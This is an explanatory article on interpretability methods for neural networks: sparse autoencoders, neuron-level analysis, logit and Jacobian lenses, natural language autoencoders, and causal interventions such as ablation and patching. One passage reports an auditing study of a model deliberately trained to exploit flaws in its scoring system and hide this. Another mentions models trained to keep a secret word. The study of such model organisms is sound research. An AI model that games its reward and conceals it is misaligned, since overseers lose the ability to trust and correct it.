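If a unit's region covers 100 pixels, the lamps cover 200, and the two share 60, the IoU is 60/240, or 0.25. Bau and colleagues summed the areas over the whole dataset and called a unit a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU was above 0.04. That threshold is lenient, because two regions of the same size pass with an overlap of only 8%. Although the method starts from the unit, the unit's name can only come from the list of 1,197 concepts.

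Bau and colleagues took a layer of 256 units from a network that recognises scenes and randomly rotated its activation space, so that each new unit was a mixture of all the old ones. Rotation loses no information, so a linear probe could do just as well afterwards, but the rotated layer had detectors for 80% fewer distinct concepts. The original units were therefore not an arbitrary set of axes, at least in that network.

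### Units with several meanings, and three concepts in two dimensions

Many units are harder to name. In InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, researchers found a unit that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An observer can learn little from a high activation in such a polysemantic neuron, because any of several kinds of input could have caused it.

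The usual explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose a layer has two units and must represent three concepts, cat, car and lamp. The network can space their directions 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When several concepts are present, their directions add up. A later unit can score a concept by projecting the activations onto that concept's direction.

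| Concepts present | Activations | Cat score | Car score | Lamp score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Car | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Lamp | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Cat and car | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the later units replace negative scores with zero, they perfectly recover any concept that occurs alone. When two concepts occur together, each is recovered at half strength, and when all three do, they cancel out. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often concepts occur together. If each is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, only about 1 in 100 inputs with at least one concept will have more than one. But if each is present in half of inputs, half of all inputs will have two or three.

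Both units in the example are polysemantic. The first is positive for cats and negative for cars and lamps, and the second is positive for cars and negative for lamps. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to store artificial concepts and found similar arrangements when the concepts were rare. The most common and important concepts tended to get their own dimensions.

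### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition is the problem, a researcher would like to recover the three directions from the two units without knowing in advance what they are. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that tries to do this. It takes an activation vector h from one layer of the first network and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. In the version that Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), the encoder is:

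z = TopK(W_enc(h − b))

W_enc has one row for each direction in the set, so the multiplication gives every direction a score, and b is a learned constant vector. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The entries of z are called latents, or features. The decoder multiplies each surviving latent by its own direction, which is a column of W_dec, and adds up the results:

ĥ = W_dec z + b

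Training adjusts W_enc, W_dec and b over a very large number of recorded activation vectors to minimise the reconstruction error:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²

Earlier SAEs replaced negative scores with zero and penalized the sum of the latents. This penalty encouraged sparsity but also made the remaining latents too small. With TopK, the researcher instead sets the number of latents that may be active, k. The largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained had 16 million latents and took its input from GPT-4.

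In the toy case, an SAE with three latents, k = 1 and b = 0 could learn exactly the three directions in the table without being given the labels "cat", "car" and "lamp". For a cat, its scores would be 1, −0.5 and −0.5. It would keep the first and return (1, 0), with no error.

When a cat and a car appear together, this SAE can do no better than return half of one direction, such as (0.5, 0), with a squared error of 0.75. A fourth latent pointing along (0.5, 0.87) would remove the error, but someone would then have to name it "cat with car". The loss is lower for short, accurate reconstructions, whether or not the directions match the ones the network uses, so a low loss cannot by itself show that an SAE has found the network's concepts.

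### Naming the features and testing the names

The directions learned in training have no names. To name one, researchers collect the passages or images that activate its latent most strongly and look for what they have in common. When there are thousands or millions of latents, they have a language model do this and write a short description of each, such as "mentions of Colorado".

Researchers then test how well the description predicts the latent's activations. In a detection test, a second language model uses the description to judge which of a set of held-out passages activate the latent. A simulation test is stricter because the second model must predict the activation at every token, and researchers compare its predictions with the real values. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced simulation in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), where GPT-4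 wrote and tested descriptions of the neurons in the much smaller GPT-2.

Scores on a detection test depend heavily on which non-activating passages it includes. If those passages are random text, "mentions of US states" would score almost as well as "mentions of Colorado", because few random passages mention any state. Including passages about Utah and Wyoming would distinguish the two descriptions. A description based on the strongest activations can also be wrong about the weaker ones, which are far more common.

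### The evidence against sparse autoencoders

Researchers can test what an SAE has missed by replacing h with ĥ and running the rest of the network. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, complained that language models do badly in this test. With one of the best SAEs of the time inserted at a single layer, a model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Papers had made the damage look small by reporting it on a linear scale, which treats a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 as equal to one from 4.5 to 5.0, although the first is much worse. Gao largely agreed, and added that researchers should also score SAEs on how well people can explain their latents. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that converting loss into computing power is difficult in practice, and that SAEs might be useful despite their errors.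 In robot policies, too, an SAE can reconstruct activations well and still break the robot's behaviour.

SAEs also find nameable features in untrained networks. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, and automatic descriptions of the latents scored about as well as those for trained transformers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares such results to a 2009 brain-scanning study in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations and found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis, which was standard at the time, did not correct for the number of spots it tested.

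Latents from a transformer with random weights can have good descriptions because the transformer still carries its input forward. A latent can respond to "Colorado" simply because the word is in the text. A good description therefore shows that the activations preserve some property of the input. To show that training produced the feature, researchers need an untrained baseline, as they do for a probe.

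Another worry is that the features an SAE finds depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations from the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. In SAEs with about 131,000 latents, only 30% of the features were shared across runs. If the network had one true list of concepts and SAEs could find it, the overlap should have been much higher.

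In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes work better on SAE features than on the activation vector. They used 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels and activations mainly from Google's language model Gemma 2 9B. They trained plain probes, such as logistic regression, on the activation vector. Their SAE probes were classifiers trained on the few latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes.

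If latents match real concepts, SAE probes should help most when the training data are poor, because the SAE has already separated out those concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this with small training sets, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. For each dataset, they chose the probe that did best on validation data, first from the plain probes alone and then with the SAE probes added, and compared the AUROC of the two choices on test data. Adding the SAE probes brought no consistent improvement under any of these conditions. SAE probes did win on some individual datasets, so reporting only those would have made the method look successful. SAEs also seemed promising for finding mislabelled data and misleading cues, but the researchers then got similar results with simpler methods.

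This is strong evidence against using SAEs to detect things that already have labels, but it is less relevant to their original purpose of finding things nobody had labelled. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Some robotics groups still use SAE features, for instance to predict failures. Google DeepMind's team reported its own negative results with SAEs on practical tasks. Smith and colleagues write in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that by the end of 2025 the team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could work on directly.

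### Were the neurons legible all along?

Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had never needed to untangle the neurons. Cammarata, who works at the AI startup Goodfire, had co-written *Zoom In* (2020), which presented the standard examples of superposition in InceptionV1. He argues in the essay that he and his colleagues misread both examples.

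In the new reading, the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news report on the essay, lists pointed fox faces, flames and the V-shaped jets of a fireboat among the things that activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels lower its activation. On this account, feature visualisation had misled everyone. ImageNet contains so many cats and dogs that the procedure could raise an activation by adding whiskers and fur, and people then mistook the whiskers for what the neuron detects.

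The other example was a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal over a set of unrelated dog neurons. The 2020 paper interpreted this as a way to store "car" so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the same structure. According to Leiphone, the "dog" neurons respond to anything symmetrical that faces the camera, and send their signal to the parts of the network that recognise cars as well as those that recognise dogs.

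Cammarata found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 and attributes this to faults in the architecture. In a network of the same size, trained on the same data but with later, ordinary improvements to the design, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. This is evidence that a network of that size doesn't have to be hard to interpret. It is weaker evidence about the original InceptionV1, whose deep layers are still hard to interpret when Cammarata retrains it.

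A further experiment tested superposition more directly. Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. If networks pack unrelated concepts together when they have too few neurons, each of those 10 should have responded to a mix of unrelated concepts. According to Leiphone, all 10 were interpretable but broader. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten that had each detected curves at a particular angle. However, curves appear in nearly every photograph, and the toy models predict superposition mainly for rare concepts. A layer full of rare concepts would be a harder test.

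Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" as an alternative to superposition, in which a neuron comes to detect related features during training. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might call it polysemantic, although each step makes sense.

Cammarata also reports a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, in which roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. The OpenAI project of 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata credits better tools and newer models for the difference, but concedes that the figure depends on how weak an activation one tries to explain and on what counts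 as one thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. A sufficiently vague description can cover almost any set of examples, so the percentage means little without a test of whether the descriptions predict anything.

Several researchers objected to the essay in an MIT Technology Review report, which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises. Christopher Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the leading models work, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall outlook much. Cammarata accepted that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that it is still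 unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Potts's objection became harder to defend in November, when Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many MLP blocks. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those blocks on every pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also found that most neurons had a single role or one that far outweighed the rest, although some were genuinely polysemantic.

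Tigges and colleagues also tested their descriptions. A judge model given only a neuron's description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is the easy form of the detection test. Simulation gave a better result. When they switched a neuron off and put simulated activations in its place, they reversed 73% of the recoverable damage, but only where the neuron was strongly active.

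Hilton's objection is about scale, and it still applies to legible neurons if a model uses too many of them at once. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons, though these made up a smaller share of their total.

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
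| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Goodfire's 7.8% figure also left out one MLP block that is active for every token. When inneratom-ai included that block, it found that the same model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, though a more efficient ranking lowers this to 12%. A list of 286,000 labeled active neurons for one token would be hard to use even if every label were right, and researchers would still have to group the neurons into larger parts.

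Whether a neuron appears to represent a single concept also depends on whether one examines its input or its output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the author of a Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, but in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. The automatic description of its inputs does not mention the name. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so even an interpretable neuron is only a small part of how the model recalls something.

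In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap also tested neurons as detectors of harmful text. They chose the neurons without labelled examples, based on what activates each neuron and what it adds to the output. These detectors generally did better than keyword or similarity search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So neurons, like SAE features, can suggest what to look for, but a plain probe is usually the better detector once labels are available.

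## Translating activations into words

Researchers have to name neurons and SAE features before they can use them. Three other methods turn an activation vector directly into text. The logit lens and the Jacobian lens each produce a ranked list of words, while a natural language autoencoder writes a short description. The outputs of all three are easy to read, but a fluent description can still be wrong.

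### The logit lens

A language model already has a way to turn its last activation vector into words. It rescales the residual stream and multiplies it by an output matrix, W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every possible next token a score. The logit lens, which dates from 2020, applies the same step to the stream at an earlier layer ℓ:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = W_U norm(h_ℓ)

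Since each layer only adds to the stream, these are the scores the model would produce if the later layers added nothing. The method needs no training or labels.

*J-Space* (2026), a tutorial on the AI platform Hugging Face, applies the lens to layers 15 to 30 of Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers of that range, the lens gives ordinary continuations such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29. The prompt does not contain the word "spider", so the lens seems to have detected an intermediate step.

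The logit lens often fails in early layers. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Belrose and colleagues found nothing interpretable before layer 21 of the language model GPT-Neo-2.7B. This is probably because W_U fits only the last layer's format, and earlier layers may represent the same concept differently. Suppose an early layer represents "spider" as (1, 0), and later layers convert this to (0, 1). If the row of W_U for "been" is (1, 0) and the row for "spider" is (0, 1), the logit lens will decode the early vector as "been".

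Belrose and colleagues' solution, the tuned lens, trains a linear map for each layer so that the readout matches the model's final prediction. But this can hide intermediate steps. For the spider prompt, each map is trained to produce "eight", so the readout may not show "spider" at any layer.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced another correction in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. If one changes the activation at layer ℓ and token t very slightly, the final layer's activations change at that token and at every later one. The Jacobian is the matrix of slopes that relates the two changes. The Jacobian lens uses its average:

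J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The average runs over source tokens t, over target tokens t′ at or after t, and over 1,000 prompts that resemble the model's training text. The result is one matrix per layer, and the readout is:

Jacobian lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

In the example with two numbers, J_ℓ would swap them. It would turn (1, 0) into (0, 1), which W_U reads correctly as "spider".

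Averaging over 1,000 prompts mostly removes the effects that are specific to one prompt and keeps the general tendency to output a word. Pushing an activation towards "spider" should make the model slightly more likely to output "spider" at some point, whatever the text is about. In the spider prompt it would also raise the score for "eight", because the later layers are computing a number of legs. In a story about a phobia it might raise the score for "afraid" instead. Because it is an average, J_ℓ only roughly approximates what the later layers, which are nonlinear, do on any particular prompt.

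On the Gemma prompt, "spiders" is the top word from layer 22 to layer 24, earlier than it appears with the logit lens. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. They use such readouts to argue that language models have something like the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists propose for the brain.

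The lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so it can only name concepts that fit in a single token. A concept that takes several tokens to write may show up as fragments or loosely related words, or not at all. An ambiguous token such as "bank" does not show which meaning is active. Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions for longer phrases, but a list of phrases, like a sum of concept directions, does not show how the concepts relate to each other.

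The readouts are also mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and the lens can miss information that isn't encoded in a form ready to be put into words. According to *J-Space*, about 25 of the lens's directions are typically active at once in the middle layers. Together they explain no more than about 10% of the variation in the activations beyond what random directions would explain.

### Natural language autoencoders

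A description in sentences could express far more than a list of words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presented a way to train a model to write such descriptions without knowing the correct ones. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) compresses an activation and rebuilds it, as an SAE does, but the compressed form is English text.

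An NLA has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which the activation vector h takes the place of one token's vector, and writes a description z of four or five short passages. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads z and outputs a vector, AR(z). Training minimises the average squared error between the two vectors:

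loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is R² for whole activation vectors, with h̄ as the average activation:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If h is (0.6, 0.8) and the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.6), the squared error is 0.08. If the average error were also 0.08, and always guessing the average activation gave an average error of 0.4, the FVE would be 0.8.

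The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer uses reinforcement learning instead because its output is discrete words, which cannot be adjusted slightly as numbers can. For the open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those with the smallest reconstruction errors more likely.

The loss doesn't require z to be true, or even readable. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text while the FVE went up. The researchers therefore use a warm start, in which both parts first train on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads passages of text and writes what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each one. A penalty then keeps the verbalizer close to this style of writing. The warm start gives an FVE of 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to 0.6–0.8.

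Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, usually on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, and released others for open models. They tested whether the descriptions contained information that the activations should hold, such as a user's occupation. Scores on all five tests improved during training, though sometimes only a little. For example, the Opus 4.6 score on questions about the properties of a text rose from 83% to 86%. The researchers acknowledge that a language model with access to the text itself would probably do well on all five tests.

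In a harder test, researchers trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. Auditing agents with an NLA could identify the root cause of the model's behavior without access to the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. However, this NLA started as a copy of the altered model, so the verbalizer's weights contained the same hidden knowledge.

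The most convincing audit case involved early versions of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In five such transcripts, the descriptions mentioned the language well before the model used it, and hardly mentioned any other foreign language. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They could check this without relying on the NLA, and later found such examples.

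### Good reconstruction from false descriptions

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation. If the verbalizer wrote "a recipe for soup" for every tax form and nothing else, the reconstructor could learn this code and rebuild the activations well, even though every description would be false.

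Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor was mostly using the ordinary meaning of the text. They also checked whether the Opus 4.6 descriptions were accurate about the input. About 64% of claims about the theme were true, compared with 28% of those about particular people or things and 24% of those about details. Many false claims were close to the truth. For example, one description for a text about Korean historical records named a real chronicle that the text did not mention.

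True claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, and deleting them made the reconstruction worse than deleting false ones did. The effect of deletion was too noisy to verify individual claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and confirming anything important by another method. They could check only claims about the text, but the most important claims are about what the model is computing.

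Independent groups have found worse results on smaller models. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested four of the NLAs that Anthropic released. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in their descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the text. Yet a second model that saw only the descriptions picked the text's true continuation out of ten options at least 96% of the time. A false description can evidently carry much correct information. The figures for unsupported claims may be slightly too high, because a claim would count as unsupported if it correctly reported something the model had inferred but the text did not imply.

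Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training. But when Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. They propose Flow-NLA, a version in which the reconstructor models the whole range of activations that fit a description instead of predicting a single one. Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information and limited the growth of unsupported claims, but did not eliminate them.

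In *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), Zhang and Turner tested how much the warm start matters. They trained one NLA for the language model Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way. For a second NLA, they told Claude to make every statement in its summaries false.

| Summaries in the warm start | Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | Plausible claims after | Final FVE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
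| Ordinary | 21% | 7.6% | 0.70 |
| Deliberately false | 0.08% | 0.7% | 0.68 |

The two NLAs thus had nearly identical reconstruction scores despite a tenfold difference in plausibility. One explanation is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. A third NLA reached an FVE of 0.67 after a warm start that used only the final paragraph of each summary, which was about the last token. Training does remove text that doesn't help reconstruction. When Zhang and Turner added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps.

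Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed one specific claim at a time in descriptions from a released Qwen NLA and measured the effect on reconstruction. Only about 2% of the 1,517 changes had a detectable effect. The test can miss real effects, so the true share is probably higher, but the reconstruction score seems to depend mainly on the gist of the description.

Dingeto also trained small NLAs on stories and marketplace scenes made from templates, so the true content was known exactly. In all five standard runs, the two parts settled on some false wording that the reconstructor relied on. That wording had little effect on a separately trained reconstructor, which suggests that the two parts had developed a private code. Such codes can therefore arise in principle, though the checks on Claude found little sign of them.

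### What the descriptions add to the text

A description can also be true but reveal nothing about the model, if the verbalizer has only worked out what the text was and what would be plausible to say about it. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) tested this on two earlier methods that use a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. On a standard set of factual questions, the better method averaged 64% with Llama 3, and the same model also scored 64% when it received the text without any activations.

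Li and colleagues then trained a model on facts about invented people, which a verbalizer could learn only from the activations. Both methods scored zero. Next, they trained the verbalizer, but not the model under study, on invented facts. The activations could not contain these facts, so a faithful verbalizer should have scored zero. The better method instead got between 12% and 45% of the answers right, depending on the question, by using its own knowledge. These experiments did not include NLAs, but an NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of the model it describes, so it is even harder to tell whether its descriptions come from the activations or from its own knowledge.

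Bazzani and Mossing (2026) offer evidence in favour of NLAs in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess when a book was written, the age group of a blogger, or the native language of someone writing in English. With almost every wording of the question, the model did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The descriptions therefore contained something the model could not report when asked directly, though some of this may come from the verbalizer's own inferences. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone, so the descriptions would add less for a model that capable.

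More training does not reliably help. Bazzani and Mossing found that scores on every test improved over the first 100 training steps, but some then got worse while reconstruction continued to improve. Rewarding true claims briefly at the end of training made the descriptions more accurate, but rewarding them throughout mostly made the descriptions vague, presumably because vague claims are less likely to be false.

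If a description explains behaviour, it should help someone predict what would change that behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with real prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 when the parameters were renamed "a" and "b". An AI agent had to predict whether such edits would change the model's behaviour, either from the transcript alone or with help from NLAs, SAEs or activation oracles, which answer questions about activations.

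None of the three tools improved the predictions. The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. This fits Šekrst and Geld's argument, though the agent could only read activations, not change them.

Models trained to hold a secret provide another test with a known answer. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) used models trained to hold a secret word that never appeared in their output, and asked oracles to name it. The oracles' numerical confidence ratings were useless, but agreement among 20 sampled answers was a good indicator of whether the answer was right. When the researchers could list the possible words in advance, having the oracle score each one worked even better.

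### Drawing activations as pictures

Some recent models generate images as well as text, so they can draw an activation instead of describing it. Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026), in *The Elephant in the Question*, take the activation at the word "animal" in "On which continent does the biggest land animal live?", rescale it, and put it in place of "thing" in the request "a photo of a thing". The model draws an elephant. Across three models, this method showed the unnamed object for 33% of test questions, compared with 3% when the request used only the word, without its activation. The activation clearly helps, but most of the pictures still showed the wrong thing. An image generator always draws something, so a convincing picture needs the same checks as a fluent description.

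## Testing whether the network uses what was decoded

Probes, SAEs and written descriptions leave a network's activations as they are. To test whether the output depends on what these methods find, researchers change the activations, run the remaining layers and see what happens to the output.

### Three ways to change an activation

Ablation removes part of the activations. To remove a direction v of length 1 from an activation vector h, researchers subtract the projection of h onto v:

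h′ = h − (v · h)v

In the light-sensor network, readings of 5 and 2 give h = (3, 0). The probe's direction for "the left side is brighter" is (1, −1), or about (0.71, −0.71) at length 1. The projection v · h is 2.12, and subtracting 2.12 times v leaves (1.5, 1.5). Removing the same direction for readings of 2 and 5 gives the same vector, so no decoder can recover which side was brighter. The output is still 3, so the network did not need that information.

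Removing most directions does more damage. For example, removing (0.6, 0.8) from the same vector leaves (1.92, −1.44) and cuts the output to 0.48. A drop in performance is therefore evidence that the network uses a property only if the drop is larger than the one caused by removing the same number of random directions. If performance does not drop, the network may still use the property, because it may hold a second copy of the information or later layers may compensate for the loss.

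Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with a language model that knows where landmarks are. Researchers run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activation of one component. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", with the saved activation in place of that component's own. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the component probably matters for recalling the location. A narrower version changes only one direction:

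h_B′ = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B)v

Here the value from run A replaces the one in run B. The two prompts should differ only in the property under study, since any other difference could also change the answer. A useful control is to patch between prompts that share the property. For example, patching from a prompt about the Louvre into one about the Eiffel Tower should leave the answer as "Paris".

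Steering adds a direction, with α setting the strength:

h′ = h + αv

If adding a "French" direction makes a model answer in French, the later layers can respond to that direction. They may not respond to it on ordinary inputs, since a large α can push the activations far outside their usual range. Any large push also changes the output somehow, so the effect should be compared with that of a random direction of the same length. Robotics groups now use all three interventions on VLA models.

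### Removing grammar from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used ablation to test whether BERT's predictions depend on the grammatical information that probes find in it. They trained a linear probe for a property, projected out the directions it used, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until no linear probe did more than one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how accurately BERT predicted words from its final layer, compared with about 94% before any removal.

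| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
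| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probe accuracy did not predict how much removing a property would harm word prediction. A probe could find the start of a phrase 85% of the time, against 59% from guessing, yet removing this information very slightly improved word prediction. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and word accuracy after removal was only 0.09. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and the number of directions removed varied greatly. But the phrase results alone show that a network can contain easily decodable information that a later step does not need.

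The result for grammatical relations is weaker than it looks, because the procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors. That destroys almost everything, and removing the same number at random did nearly as much damage. Elazar and colleagues also gave BERT the true labels back and retrained the word-prediction step. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had removed other information as well.

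In these tests, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, accuracy was about 57% before they removed anything. Removing information about where phrases end lowered it by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions. Whether BERT "uses" phrase boundaries therefore depends on the task. The effect of removing part-of-speech information (12 tags) also varied by type of word. With the word hidden, accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns.

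*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found the original removal method too imprecise. In two of three cases, removing random directions hurt the network's performance more than removing the directions the method chose. This did not happen with mean projection or LEACE, which are more precise.

### The board inside a network trained on Othello moves

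The best-known case in which researchers decoded a network's representation and then changed it involves the board game Othello. Two players, one with black discs and one with white, take turns placing them on an eight-by-eight board. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A player therefore has to know the colours of the discs on the board to know which moves are legal.

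Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million lists of random legal moves in the board game Othello. Each move was one of 60 symbols, such as "A4", and the network was not given the board, the rules or information about which squares are neighbours. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. A second version, trained without the roughly one quarter of possible games that open with C5, made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time. This version could not have memorised the missing games, so Li and colleagues looked for a representation of the board.

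Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer misclassified only 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in a nonlinear form.

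To test whether the moves depended on this board, they changed one square at a time. They kept the probe's weights fixed and used gradient descent on the activations:

h′ = h − α ∂loss/∂h

The loss measures how far the probe's output is from the target board, so repeated steps to reduce it change the activations until the probe's output shows, for example, a black disc on E6 instead of a white one. The researchers edited the latest move's vector at several successive layers, because each layer also uses the unedited vectors for earlier moves and can partly undo the change.

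If the new board had eight legal moves, the researchers took the network's top eight predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. Scored against the new board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it. The edits worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network's training data contained no game that led to such a board, so these predictions are hard to explain as memorised responses.

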